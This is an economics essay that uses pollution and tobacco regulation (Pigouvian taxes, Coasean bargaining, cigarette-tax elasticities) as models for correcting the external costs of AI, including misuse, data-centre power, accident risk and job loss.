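# Tobacco and Environmental Regulation as Models for Governing the External Costs of AI

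## External costs and the main ways to correct them

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that falls on people who didn't choose it and aren't compensated for it. For example, a steelworks that burns coal dirties the laundry and harms the lungs of people living nearby, but the price of steel doesn't include either cost. Economists have studied how to correct such costs for about a century, and governments have tried taxes, tradable permits, technical standards, approval before sale, liability in court, insurance and compulsory disclosure. The best-studied cases are pollution and tobacco. Artificial intelligence (AI) can also impose external costs. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear a cost that the model's price doesn't include. Whether the instruments used for pollution and tobacco would also work for AI depends partly on some fairly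 simple economics.

The private cost of an activity is what the person or firm deciding on it pays, such as wages, materials and fuel. Its social cost is the private cost plus the external cost. The figure that matters for a decision is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, because a firm decides whether to make another tonne by comparing what the tonne will earn with what the firm itself will pay. If part of the cost lands on somebody else, the firm makes too much. (The harm a smoker does to his own future health is an internality, and the case for correcting it rests on different grounds.)

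The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its standard form. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, he compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. In the fourth edition, of 1932, he wrote that factory smoke in large towns "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community", and he listed damage to buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and the need for more artificial light. Two parties to a contract cannot remove such a loss by changing the contract, because the loss falls on someone outside it. The state can, and Pigou considered "bounties and taxes" its most obvious tools. His examples included the special taxes on the alcohol trade, which made extra police and prisons necessary, and the British petrol duty, which paid for roads. For town planning, where everyone's building affects everyone else's, he thought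 the government might also need direct control.

Scholars disagree about how far Pigou recommended such taxes. The usual account, as in Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou*, is that he advocated taxing harmful activities to discourage them. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, call this a mistake. In their reading, he had no general programme of taxing externalities but analysed policies case by case, always asking whether the government of the day was competent to carry them out. The 1932 text seems to fall between these views, since it clearly presents taxes as a remedy but the passage gives no formula for the rate. Under the modern textbook rule, a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equals the external cost of one more unit, so that whoever makes the decision faces the full cost.

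### A worked example

Suppose competing firms emit smoke when they make a product. The marginal benefit, meaning what some buyer would pay for the next unit, is 100 − *q* dollars, where *q* is the number of units. Each unit costs the firms $20 to make, and its smoke does $30 of damage to the neighbours.

Left alone, the firms sell to everyone willing to pay at least $20. Setting 100 − *q* = 20 gives an output of 80. But the social cost of a unit is $50, and setting 100 − *q* = 50 gives a best output of 50. Every unit beyond the fiftieth is worth less to its buyer than it costs society. On the eightieth the shortfall is $30, and it shrinks steadily to nothing at the fiftieth, so the total loss is the area of a triangle:

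½ × (80 − 50) × 30 = 450.

The best output is above zero. Fifty units still do $1,500 of damage, but society is better off with them than without them because buyers value them at more than their total cost, including that damage.

A tax of $30 a unit raises the firms' cost per unit to $50. The price rises to match, and buyers buy only 50 units. To set this tax, the regulator must know how much damage each unit does and be able to count the units. It doesn't need to know how much people want the product or what the product costs to make.

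A cap of 50 units achieves the same result by fixing the quantity. If firms may trade the rights to produce, a right will sell for $30, because the fiftieth unit is worth $50 and costs $20 to make. But choosing the number 50 requires knowledge of the damage, the firms' costs and the buyers' demand. Suppose demand is stronger than the regulator believes, so that marginal benefit is really 120 − *q*. The best output is then 70. The $30 tax leads to that output without adjustment, while the cap of 50 blocks twenty units worth making, at a loss of $200. Goulder and Parry point out in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (2008) that a tax has this advantage when every unit does the same damage. Where the damage from each extra unit rises steeply, a cap can be better.

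Under full liability, the firms compensate the neighbours for all the damage, here $30 a unit. Their cost is again $50 a unit, and they again make 50 units. The government doesn't have to set a figure in advance, but a court must work out afterwards who caused the damage and what it was worth. The neighbours must also find it worthwhile to sue, and the firms must still have the money to pay. If firms expect any of these conditions to fail, they will treat the damage as costing them less than $30 a unit.

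| | Output | Buyers' gain | Firms' profit | Government revenue | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | −2,400 | 800 |
| Tax of $30 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 | −1,500 | 1,250 |
| Cap of 50, permits given to firms | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 0 | −1,500 | 1,250 |
| Cap of 50, permits auctioned | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 | −1,500 | 1,250 |
| Full liability | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |

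Every policy recovers the lost $450, but the policies differ in whether the treasury, the firms or the neighbours receive the $1,500 that the restriction creates. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) derives the same pattern for eight policies, in a model like this one except that each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last. One of the eight is a subsidy that pays polluters to cut back. It gives them the same reason to stop at the right point, since they lose a payment for each unit they make, but the money goes from the treasury to the polluters.

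The example assumes that each unit always gives off the same amount of smoke. Fullerton notes that a tax on the product works as well as a tax on the pollution only in that special case. Suppose the firms could fit a filter that removed all the smoke for $10 a unit. Under a tax on smoke, they would fit it, pay no tax, and sell 70 units, for a total gain of $2,450. Under a tax on the product, they would owe $30 a unit with or without the filter, so they would leave it off and the gain would stay at $1,250. Goulder and Parry make the same point about taxes on electricity, which reduce consumption but give power stations no reason to switch fuels or install scrubbers.

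### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase, an economist then at the University of Virginia, objected to the whole approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory from hurting its neighbours hurts the factory. The aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and sometimes the cheapest way to do that is for the victim to move. In one of his examples, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, next to a rancher whose cattle trample $3 of it. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he will offer anything under $3 to have the land left idle, and the farmer will accept anything over $2, so they can agree that the farmer will stop planting. A rule that made the rancher pay for trampled crops but left no room for such a bargain would keep the farmer spending $10 on a crop worth only $9 after the damage.

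Coase then argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the best output whichever side has the legal right. The smoke example supports this if the firms and their customers are treated as one party. If the firms have the right to emit smoke, the neighbours gain $900 when output falls from 80 to 50, while the other side loses only $450, so any payment from the neighbours between those figures leaves both sides better off. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, they will want at least $1,500 to accept the smoke from 50 units, and those units are worth $2,750 to the firms and customers after production costs. Output is 50 in both cases, and the law determines only which side pays the other.

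The economist George Stigler named this the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) gives a version that is logically true, in which rational people who can transact at no cost will reach an efficient allocation however the law first distributes the rights. Showing that they will reach the *same* allocation in every case requires further assumptions, including that lack of wealth does not limit what people can offer. That assumption fails if, for example, poor neighbours value clean air at $900 but cannot raise $450.

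Fullerton lists what such a bargain needs. The law must make clear who holds the right. The parties must be able to find each other, negotiate and enforce a deal cheaply. Nobody must be able to enjoy the result without paying, which in effect means that the parties must be few. Smoke over a city fails at least the last two conditions. If 900 neighbours share the $900 gain equally, each has one dollar at stake, less than the cost of attending a meeting, and each does best if the others pay. Coase himself wrote that government regulation seemed particularly likely to help with smoke, because it affects so many people. As Medema stresses, Coase treated costless bargaining as a useful fiction, which took up 14 of the article's 44 pages. Coase's larger argument was that markets, firms and governments are all costly and imperfect, so it is sensible to compare them in each case, including the option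 of doing nothing.

The more serious AI risks are even further from meeting the conditions for bargaining than smoke is. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would have to bargain with nearly everyone, including people in other countries. Most of these people cannot know beforehand whether they will be harmed. It is also unclear what right they would be selling, since no one has a settled entitlement to be free of a small added chance of a large accident.

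AI might itself lower the transaction costs of bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts that programs that search and negotiate for people will cut these costs dramatically, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. Lower transaction costs could well help settle disputes between neighbours, or between a website and the companies that copy its text. They would do much less about a widely shared risk. Even if agents negotiated for free, the people they represent would still rather let others pay to reduce the risk, and no agent could sell a right that the law has not defined.

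### How to compare the instruments

Where bargaining fails, a government has several instruments that look equally good in the worked example, so the choice among them depends on factors the example leaves out. Goulder and Parry's list of criteria overlaps with Fullerton's, and five of these criteria matter most here.

A policy is cost-effective if it achieves a given reduction in harm as cheaply as possible. For pollution, this requires the last tonne removed to cost the same at every firm, which a common price on pollution achieves but a uniform rule generally does not. Goulder and Parry cite a review of 14 simulation studies. In all but two, taxes or tradable permits cut the cost of reducing pollution by 40 to 95 percent compared with rules such as mandated technologies and fixed standards. Goulder and Parry add that the advantage can be modest where firms are much alike and may shrink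 sharply as the reduction approaches 100 percent. The second caveat matters for AI because, for some dangers, the aim is to prevent the harm altogether.

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel and electricity, so higher energy prices hurt them more unless the government returns the revenue from pollution taxes or permit sales to them. Giving permits away free tends to widen the gap between rich and poor, because the profits go to shareholders, who are mostly better off.

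A tax and a cap perform differently when the regulator misjudges demand, but enforceability alone can settle the choice of policy. An inspector can easily see whether a power station has a working scrubber, but nobody can meter the fertiliser running off every field. A tax that is easy to evade may even make things worse. Fullerton describes how a tanker can dump its waste by opening its drain in a truck wash while the sprays are running.

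The last criterion is political feasibility, on which the policies economists prefer do badly. In 2008 Goulder and Parry found mandates, standards and free permits far more common than pollution taxes or fully auctioned permits, and suspected that polluters' influence was the reason. Firms may prefer a cap with free permits because it gives them $1,500 in the table above. Environmentalists and industry can therefore both support limits on quantity, at the expense of consumers, who hardly notice. Fullerton cites a study in which new limits on cotton dust raised the share prices of textile companies.

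Both papers conclude that no instrument is best on every criterion. In Goulder and Parry's scoring, a pollution tax that replaces other taxes has the advantage on four of the five criteria, all except political feasibility. Free permits and direct regulation do better on political feasibility but worse on cost. Goulder and Parry did not score enforcement or uncertainty because the rankings on those depend too heavily on the pollutant. That omission is awkward for AI, where those two criteria may matter most.

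People who discuss AI compare it to tobacco and pollution because governments have tried most of these instruments on one or the other for long enough to measure the effects. Both cases also seem similar to AI in that companies profit from a product many people want, while people who never bought it bear part of the harm.

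## Which AI harms are external and which fall on the user

Most of the harm from a cigarette falls on the person who smokes it. Economists working out the right cigarette tax therefore had to separate several harms that public debate tends to add together, and anyone proposing a tax or rule for AI has to do the same.

The costs of smoking fall on four groups. The largest cost is to the smoker's own health. *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim, 2020), a review of the research, gives estimates of this cost from $34 to $338 a pack. The cost to people who live with the smoker comes next, at about $8.18 a pack in 2020 prices, according to Sloan and colleagues. Strangers breathe some of the smoke in bars and workplaces, and taxpayers and other members of the smoker's insurance plan pay some of the medical bills.

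Harm to strangers and costs to public budgets are usually considered external costs. Harm to the smoker's household is harder to classify, and Sloan and colleagues called it "quasi-external". A smoker who cares about his family may already take their health into account, in which case a tax would correct for that harm twice. But DeCicca and colleagues point out that bargaining within a household can go badly for children and for the partner with less money. The average American cigarette tax was $2.82 a pack in January 2020, which is far too low if the household's $8.18 counts as an external cost and probably too high if it doesn't.

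Even smoke in a restaurant is not clearly an external harm, because the owner controls the air in the room and loses customers if it is unpleasant. The kind of bargain Coase described can therefore happen through ordinary business. Many hotel chains and some restaurant chains banned smoking long before any law required it.

### Do smokers pay their way?

Manning, Keeler and Newhouse (1989) asked whether smokers cover the costs they impose on public programmes and insurance. They found that nonsmokers subsidise smokers' medical care and life insurance, but smokers subsidise nonsmokers' pensions and nursing homes because they die earlier and collect less. The net external cost was about 15 cents a pack and the average tax was 38 cents, so they concluded that smokers "probably pay their way". Drinkers paid only about half of the external costs of their drinking.

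*Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking* (Viscusi, 1994) updated the calculation and got a stranger result. Its figures, in dollars per pack, depend heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar counts for less with each year of delay.

| Cost to others per pack | 0% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Group life insurance | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
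| Sick leave and fires | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Nursing homes | −0.60 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Pensions | −2.89 | −1.19 | −0.37 |
| Net (before rounding) | −1.63 | −0.30 | 0.32 |

The pension savings from a smoker's early death come decades after the smoker buys the pack, so a higher discount rate shrinks them more than it shrinks the medical bills. At a rate of 3 percent, which Viscusi thought most reasonable, each pack saves other people 30 cents. He wrote that, taken at face value, this means the government should subsidise cigarettes. An essay on sin taxes published by NIHCM, a health-care foundation, calls the saving the "death benefit".

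Viscusi's table counts an early death as a saving because it covers only what other people pay. The smoker's lost years belong in the much larger account of harm to himself. The budget figure is a misleading measure of how bad smoking is, because by that measure the best cigarette would be one that killed its users on the day they retired.

DeCicca and colleagues also raise a technical objection from Browning. Suppose the government subsidises health care because people care whether their neighbours get treated, and has set the subsidy at the level that concern justifies. Then a small change in the amount of treatment makes society neither better nor worse off, so the tax should not include the smoker's effect on the health budget. If the subsidy instead leads people to use too much care, smoking adds to that waste and the tax should include the effect. Most studies have assumed the second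 case without arguing for it.

The data are also too weak to justify such precise figures. Smokers differ from nonsmokers in income, schooling and attitude to risk, so some of the gap in their health would exist without cigarettes. Darden, Gilleskie and Strumpf followed one group of Americans over 46 years and found that smokers died 9.3 years earlier on average. After adjusting for such differences, they attributed only 4.3 of those years to smoking.

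Manning and colleagues also left out second-hand smoke because they judged the evidence too thin. Viscusi included it, though he had many doubts about the government's risk estimates. In his worst case, the external cost was 43 cents a pack, according to Reason magazine, while taxes averaged 53 cents. Sloan and colleagues' later estimate, without the household costs, was 66 cents in 2020 prices. External costs counted this way can't justify a tax of $2.82, so a defender of that tax has to count the harm to families or the harm smokers do to themselves.

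### When people harm their future selves

Harm to oneself isn't automatically a reason for a tax. People ski and ride motorcycles knowing the risks. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model of rational addiction, smoking is also a choice made knowing the risks. A cigarette today makes the smoker want more tomorrow, but he takes this into account before he starts. An article from the Cato Institute describes the smoker of standard economics as fully informed, forward-looking and rational. If smokers are like this, a tax higher than the external cost of smoking makes them worse off.

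In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept most of this model but gave the smoker a self-control problem. He discounts the future in the ordinary way, then multiplies everything after today by a further fraction, β. Suppose a pack gives him $25 of pleasure beyond its price and, after ordinary discounting, does $33 of later damage to his health. When he considers next week's pack, both figures lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and he decides not to smoke it. When next week arrives, the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the damage. If β is 0.6, he counts the damage as $19.80, which is less than the $25 of pleasure, so he smokes the pack.

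The $13.20 he overlooks is an internality. A tax of $13.20 a pack would make him stick to his earlier plan, and he might even vote for it. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

Gruber and Kőszegi couldn't tell from the data whether smokers behave like this or like Becker and Murphy's, because the two models predict similar responses to prices. They assumed a value for β, which largely determines the size of the best tax. Other methods give very different answers. Jin and colleagues compared smokers in general with highly educated, well-informed people and estimated an internality of $3.61 a pack in 2010. Chaloupka, Levy and White paid 397 smokers to quit, found that the smokers had been far too optimistic about how they would respond to the money, and estimated an internality of about $57 a pack.

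Other models of addiction can even reverse the policy. Bernheim and Rangel describe addicts who smoke by mistake when something in their surroundings sets off a craving. Under some conditions, the best tax in their model is negative. A tax might fail here because someone who will smoke at any price just pays more. More data also won't settle a philosophical problem. Gruber and Kőszegi favor a smoker's long-term plans over the desire for a cigarette now, and it isn't obvious that this desire should count for nothing.

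### One tax for many kinds of buyer

Buyers differ in how much harm they overlook, but they all pay the same tax. Let *e* be the external cost of a pack. For each group *i* of buyers, let *m* be the harm they overlook and *r* the number of packs they give up when the tax rises by a cent. The best tax is then

*t* = *e* + (Σ *rᵢmᵢ*) / (Σ *rᵢ*),

the external cost plus the average overlooked harm, with each group weighted by how strongly it responds to price. To see why, take a buyer who is just on the point of giving up a pack. He values it at its full price, so by stopping he loses a benefit that exceeds the cost of production by exactly the tax. In return society avoids *e* and he avoids *m*. The tax should rise until, averaged over the people who respond to it, the gain and the loss are equal.

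Suppose the external cost is $1 a pack. Half of the drop in purchases caused by a tax comes from buyers who overlook $8 of harm to themselves, and half from buyers who overlook nothing. The best tax is 1 + ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = $5. That is too low for the first group, who should face $9, and too high for the second, who should face $1, but no single rate does better. If the buyers who overlook the harm are also so addicted that they account for only a tenth of the drop, the best tax falls to $1.80, although the harm to them is the same. This calculation treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky have a more general formula that also allows for redistribution between rich and poor.

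A measure that reaches only the people who make the mistake would avoid the problem, and a good warning comes closer to that than a tax does. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and FDA Tobacco Regulations*, DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues (2016) find that where internalities remain uncorrected, a tax or a nudge that reduces smoking improves welfare, while a paternalistic rule may improve or worsen it. They add that the gain from a new policy depends on how much existing policy corrects. With $2.82 of tax already in place, the example above supports adding $2.18, not $5.

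This way of thinking caused a public dispute when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighed the costs and benefits of graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The agency valued the health that smokers would gain by smoking less, then subtracted part of that value for the pleasure they would lose. Suppose the health cost is $33 a pack. A fully rational smoker must get at least $33 of enjoyment from the pack beyond its price, or he wouldn't smoke it, so persuading him to stop gains him nothing. If he gets only $11, stopping gains him $22. The deduction for lost pleasure is then one-third of the health gain, which was within the range the FDA used.

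Critics found it absurd to claim that smokers lose anything of value when they quit, and the subject reached the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner objected that most people start smoking when young, and that laws against selling cigarettes to minors show that society already regards starting as irrational. Levy, Norton and Smith replied that deducting smokers' loss from the rule's benefits follows from standard behavioural economics. They seem right about the principle, because a deduction of zero would mean that no adult gets anything from smoking. But most of the rule's benefit depends on the size of the deduction, which is based on the same shaky estimates of self-control as the tax.

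### Sorting the harms from AI

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, examine why eight kinds of harm from AI might be external costs. Pollution from the power stations that supply data centres is the easiest case, because it is external for the same reason as smoke from a steelworks. Faivre and Cen warn against charging for this pollution twice, so if a carbon tax already covers a power station's emissions, a tax on AI should exclude them.

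Misuse by third parties, such as the attack on a hospital's computers, is also external. It involves both the criminal's decision to attack and the developer's earlier decision to release a model that makes attacks easier. Besides suffering the damage, the victims pay for insurance and stronger defences. Because most users of the same model don't misuse it, a charge on every use would fall mainly on harmless activity, while the developer's choice of safeguards might matter far more.

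A catastrophic accident, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system, would mostly harm people with no say in the decision to build it. The developer's owners and staff would suffer too, but they would weigh only their own losses. The external cost is the added probability of the accident multiplied by the loss to others, so an added one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar loss to others has an external cost of $1 million. But nobody has a reliable figure for the probability. Faivre and Cen also count public fear as a cost, even if the accident never happens. Public fear is a poor basis for a tax because the charge would rise with alarm even if the danger had not increased.

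Emotional dependence on chatbots is closer to smoking than to smoke. The user chooses the conversation and bears most of the harm, so the case for intervening rests on what she overlooks, with a quasi-external share for her family. The rule for the best tax shows why a general charge would help little. Suppose dependent users overlook $50 of harm a month but supply only 2 percent of the response to price, and everyone else overlooks nothing. The best tax is $1 a month, which would barely affect the people in trouble. A developer can also change how a chatbot behaves towards a lonely user much more easily than a tobacco company can take the addiction out of nicotine. For children, the argument that Chaloupka and colleagues made about smoking applies with some force. (Some families have gone to court instead, which is a question of liability.)

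Safety research has the opposite problem, because its benefits spill over to other developers. It is a public good when one developer's use of a finding doesn't limit anyone else's and it is hard to keep others from using it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million. The total savings of $20 million exceed the cost, but no developer will pay for the project alone. The remedy is a subsidy, shared funding or public research. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that no single company will fully fund testing tools and incident reporting. Some safety work doesn't have this problem, because a company that makes its own product more reliable can charge for the improvement.

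When one AI company releases a model early, its rivals lose customers, which is ordinary competition. But if the rivals respond by cutting their own testing short, people outside the industry face more risk. The early release then has an external cost beyond the risk of the model itself, and the company has no reason to take that cost into account. Competition also means that a company that slows down alone may achieve little, if its customers move to a less careful rival.

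Some of the remaining harms can fall on either the user or other people. A user who gets a false answer from a chatbot has bought a faulty product and can switch to another. If she publishes the answer and strangers rely on it, the harm to them is external. The harm to job applicants rejected by a biased system is also external, because they didn't choose the system. However, Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

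### The hard case of job loss

Faivre and Cen write that labour substitution "is not itself an externality", and most economists would agree. A worker who loses her job to AI does bear a cost that resembles an external one, because she didn't choose it and often nobody compensates her.

Some harms work only through prices. Suppose human translators sell 1,000 pages a month at $10 each, and competition from AI pushes the price down to $6. If the translators keep selling the same number of pages, they lose $4,000 and their customers save $4,000. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht 2026) describes one person's lost revenue as "someone else's cost savings". Customers may also order pages that weren't worth $10 to them, which is a further gain. Smoke, by contrast, damages the neighbours' lungs without improving anyone else's. A tax that kept translation at $10 would protect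 the translators only by making customers pay more and blocking the extra pages. If the translators deserve help, the government can give it to them directly.

The economist Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026) in an interview for *Fortune* that less work could mean unemployment, but it could also mean shorter weeks, more holidays or a longer retirement. Forty percent unemployment and a three-day week involve the same amount of work but differ in who does it and who gets paid.

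The same test applies to electricity bills near data centres. If bills rise because data centres bid for scarce power, residents lose and power sellers gain. But utilities also build lines and power stations for data centres, and when the expected demand doesn't appear, regulators may let them recover the cost from all their customers. This is a real external cost, because the data centre doesn't pay for what it caused. In response, Ohio requires large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

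Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that when a firm replaces workers with AI, it reduces spending on the whole industry's products, because workers are also customers. The firm keeps all of the savings on wages but bears only its own share of the lost sales, which is 1/*N* if there are *N* identical firms. Other firms bear the rest.

In the paper's illustrative numbers, scaled to a task that costs $100 in wages, AI does the task for $30 and saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her income elsewhere and so loses $70, half of which she would have spent on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore removes $35 of demand. With seven firms, the one that automates loses $5 of that and its rivals together lose $30. The cost of adapting a task to AI rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. A firm acting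 alone stops when that cost reaches $65, its $70 saving minus its own $5 loss, after automating 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would subtract the full $35 loss and stop at 35 percent.

Both sides lose from the difference. At 35 percent, automation adds about $6.13 of profit per original job, and at 65 percent only $1.63. Average worker income per original job falls from $75.50 to $54.50. Yet no firm can gain by holding back, whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement would collapse. A basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either, because neither alters the comparison between automating one more task and leaving it alone. A tax of $30 per automated task would, and it would bring the firms down to 35 percent. (How a government could measure such a thing is a separate difficulty.)

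The result depends on several conditions. A monopolist automates the right amount because it bears the whole loss of demand. If displaced workers find jobs that pay as well as their old ones, the effect disappears, and if the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little and should be subsidized. In the version where every task is equally easy to automate, the effect also disappears with these numbers once owners spend half their profits on the industry's products. In the version above, the same spending only reduces automation from 65 to about 61 percent.

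The basic model's treatment of the missing $35 raises a deeper difficulty. Total output in that model is fixed, so when spending falls, the industry sells the same goods at a lower price, and those who still buy them gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this gain out because they add up only profits and wages, though they concede, when they discuss more productive AI, that their measure understates the benefit to consumers. To that extent, their layoffs resemble the translators' case after all. Albrecht, writing about a different forecast of an AI-driven collapse, adds that owners spend some of the income that goes to them and that their savings finance investment.

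The argument is stronger where money leaves a market or where people can't insure themselves. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy in which layoffs reduce demand for local services. This effect can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs, but it persists if they move away or find work elsewhere, because their spending goes with them. Bayraktar (2026) notes in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* that price effects can also be inefficient when markets are missing, for instance when a laid-off worker can't borrow to retrain. In his simulations, automation lowers long-run consumption if ownership is concentrated and workers struggle to gain new skills, and raises it under more favourable assumptions. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between these two outcomes.

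Job loss is mainly a problem of distribution. There may be a case for a corrective tax, but nobody has established it yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis. Profits falling during mass layoffs would be a sign of a crisis, but they say this would take more and faster displacement than has happened so far. Faivre and Cen count lost payroll taxes as a further spillover, which raises the same question as the dispute over smokers' pensions. The lost taxes are a real cost to the budget, but that cost exists because governments chose to tax wages, and they could tax something else.

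### Where AI differs from smoke and pollution

AI's benefits to its users are much larger and less doubtful than those of cigarettes to smokers. Economists disagree about whether smokers lose anything by quitting, but few would doubt that a programmer or a doctor loses something by giving up a useful AI tool. AI also benefits some people who never use it, such as a patient who takes a drug it helped to discover. A corrective charge should account for these external benefits, and one set too high could do more damage than it prevents. Regulators can often make power stations and steelworks cleaner without giving up the electricity or the steel. AI's harms may be harder to separate from its benefits, because the same ability that helps an engineer find a security flaw may also help a criminal.

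Some of the worst harm from AI could also be sudden. Smoking kills slowly, which leaves time to correct a mistake. According to research that DeCicca and colleagues review, people who quit before 35 avoid almost all of the extra risk of death, and those who quit between 45 and 54 regain six of the ten years they would have lost. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades. A government can start with a low tax on cigarettes or carbon and raise it as the evidence comes in. Data-centre pollution and dependence on chatbots would probably also cause smaller harms that governments could learn from, but a catastrophic accident might happen without any smaller harms before it.

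Little damage from AI has been measured so far, which makes it hard to set any rate. Researchers have followed smokers for decades and still disagree about whether a pack costs other people money or saves it. Faivre and Cen find a measurement problem for every harm on their list, from separating AI's electricity use from that of other computing to estimating the chance of a disaster. The danger could still be large, particularly from an accident that can only happen once.

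AI also changes much faster than the law usually does. The federal cigarette tax stayed at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while cigarettes changed enough that Viscusi had to adjust his estimates of smoking's costs for falling tar levels. A tax rate or safety threshold for AI could be out of date within a year.

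## Corrective taxes and what cigarettes and carbon show

A corrective tax reduces harm only if people respond to it, and the worked example assumed that they would. Cigarette and carbon taxes provide decades of evidence on how people respond. Between 2000 and 2020, American states raised their cigarette taxes more than 140 times, and the average state and federal tax rose from $0.76 a pack to $2.82.

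Smoking also fell, from more than 40 percent of American adults in 1965 to fewer than 14 percent in 2018. But DeCicca and colleagues doubt that taxes caused most of the decline. Between 1965 and 1990, taxes shrank as a share of the price, yet smoking declined, probably because people were learning that cigarettes kill. Smoking rates also change slowly, since most of this year's smokers were smokers last year. Researchers could predict most of the decline through 2010 from the make-up of the smoking population in 1995 alone.

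### Separating the tax from everything else

Before 2000, many economists compared places with high and low cigarette taxes at a single moment. Places with high taxes usually had fewer smokers, but that could be because people who dislike smoking both smoke less and vote for higher taxes. Since then, most researchers have compared states that changed their taxes with states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences.

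Suppose smoking falls from 20 to 17 percent of adults in a state that raises its cigarette tax, and from 24 to 22 percent in a state that doesn't. Smoking fell by three points in the first state and two in the second, so the tax increase accounts for one point, provided that both states would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Someone who compared only the final rates could credit the tax with the whole five-point gap, although four of those points existed before the tax rose.

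That proviso fails if the states that raise taxes are the ones where smoking is already falling faster, and the method then overstates the tax's effect. Many researchers therefore allow each state its own trend, but that trend can absorb any effect of the tax that builds up slowly, which makes the estimate too low. A randomised trial could settle the matter, but *Directions in the Economics of Smoking* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2017), a short survey of the field, notes that no field experiment has ever assigned cigarette taxes at random.

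### How much less people smoke

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. In a widely cited review from 2000, Chaloupka and Warner put it between −0.4 and −0.7 for cigarettes among adults. About half of the response came from people who quit or never started, and the rest from people who smoked less. The elasticity of participation, meaning whether someone smokes at all, was therefore between −0.2 and −0.35.

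Most estimates since 2000 put the participation elasticity between −0.1 and −0.3, according to DeCicca and colleagues, so a 10 percent price rise would reduce the number of adult smokers by 1 to 3 percent. Some of the most careful estimates are smaller. Callison and Kaestner studied 22 large tax increases in 19 states and matched each state with others where smoking had been following a similar trend. They found an elasticity of −0.015, which means that a 10 percent price rise would lead fewer than two smokers in a thousand to stop.

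DeCicca and Kenkel reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They modeled the American population from 1995 to 2010 and calculated the smoking rate that each elasticity implied. An elasticity of −0.2 implied a 2010 rate about 10 percent lower than the actual one. Even −0.1 implied too few smokers, while zero implied too many, so the true elasticity probably lies between −0.1 and zero.

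The older estimates were probably too large because they mixed up the effect of the tax with that of local dislike of smoking. DeCicca and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. Significance can also depend on the analyst's choices. In an Austrian study, *Price Policy and Taxation as Effective Strategies for Tobacco Control*, Felsinger and Groman (2022) used yearly data from 1997 to 2015 and found an elasticity of −0.66 that was not statistically significant. After they dropped two unusual years and one variable, it was −0.69 and significant. The two estimates are close, but nineteen yearly figures are too few to support much confidence in either.

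The evidence has changed most for teenagers. Economists expected them to be more responsive to price than adults because they have less money and are less addicted, and a 1981 study found a participation elasticity of −1.20. There were always reasons to doubt this, since teenagers often smoke to win acceptance and nearly all of those who smoke buy the more expensive brands. In 2002, DeCicca, Kenkel and Mathios used a survey that had followed American students since eighth grade. They found the large effects of earlier work when they compared students across states at one point in time, but the effect of tax changes on who started smoking was much smaller and not distinguishable from zero.

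Carpenter and Cook found price elasticities of smoking between −0.23 and −0.56 in surveys of high-school students from 1991 to 2005. Hansen, Sabia and Rees added the surveys up to 2013 and found a much smaller effect, with little sign of any from 2007 on. They suggest that the teenagers still at risk of smoking are the ones who care least about the price, though they couldn't test this.

### The public-health reading

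Public-health researchers are more confident in tobacco taxes. *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* (US National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization, 2016) calls a significant rise in tax and price "the single most consistently effective tool for reducing tobacco use". It estimates the price elasticity of demand at about −0.4 in rich countries and −0.5 in poorer ones, and concludes that young people generally respond more to price than older people.

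For adults, the two readings are closer than they sound. The figure of −0.4 covers all the cigarettes people buy, while DeCicca and colleagues concentrate on whether people smoke at all. If half of the response comes from participation, −0.4 implies a participation elasticity of −0.2, in the middle of their range. Their evidence is also mostly American, so it says little about countries where incomes are lower and cigarettes have been growing more affordable. The disagreement over teenagers is real, and there the newer American studies have the better design. (At least one author of the sceptical review has disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.)

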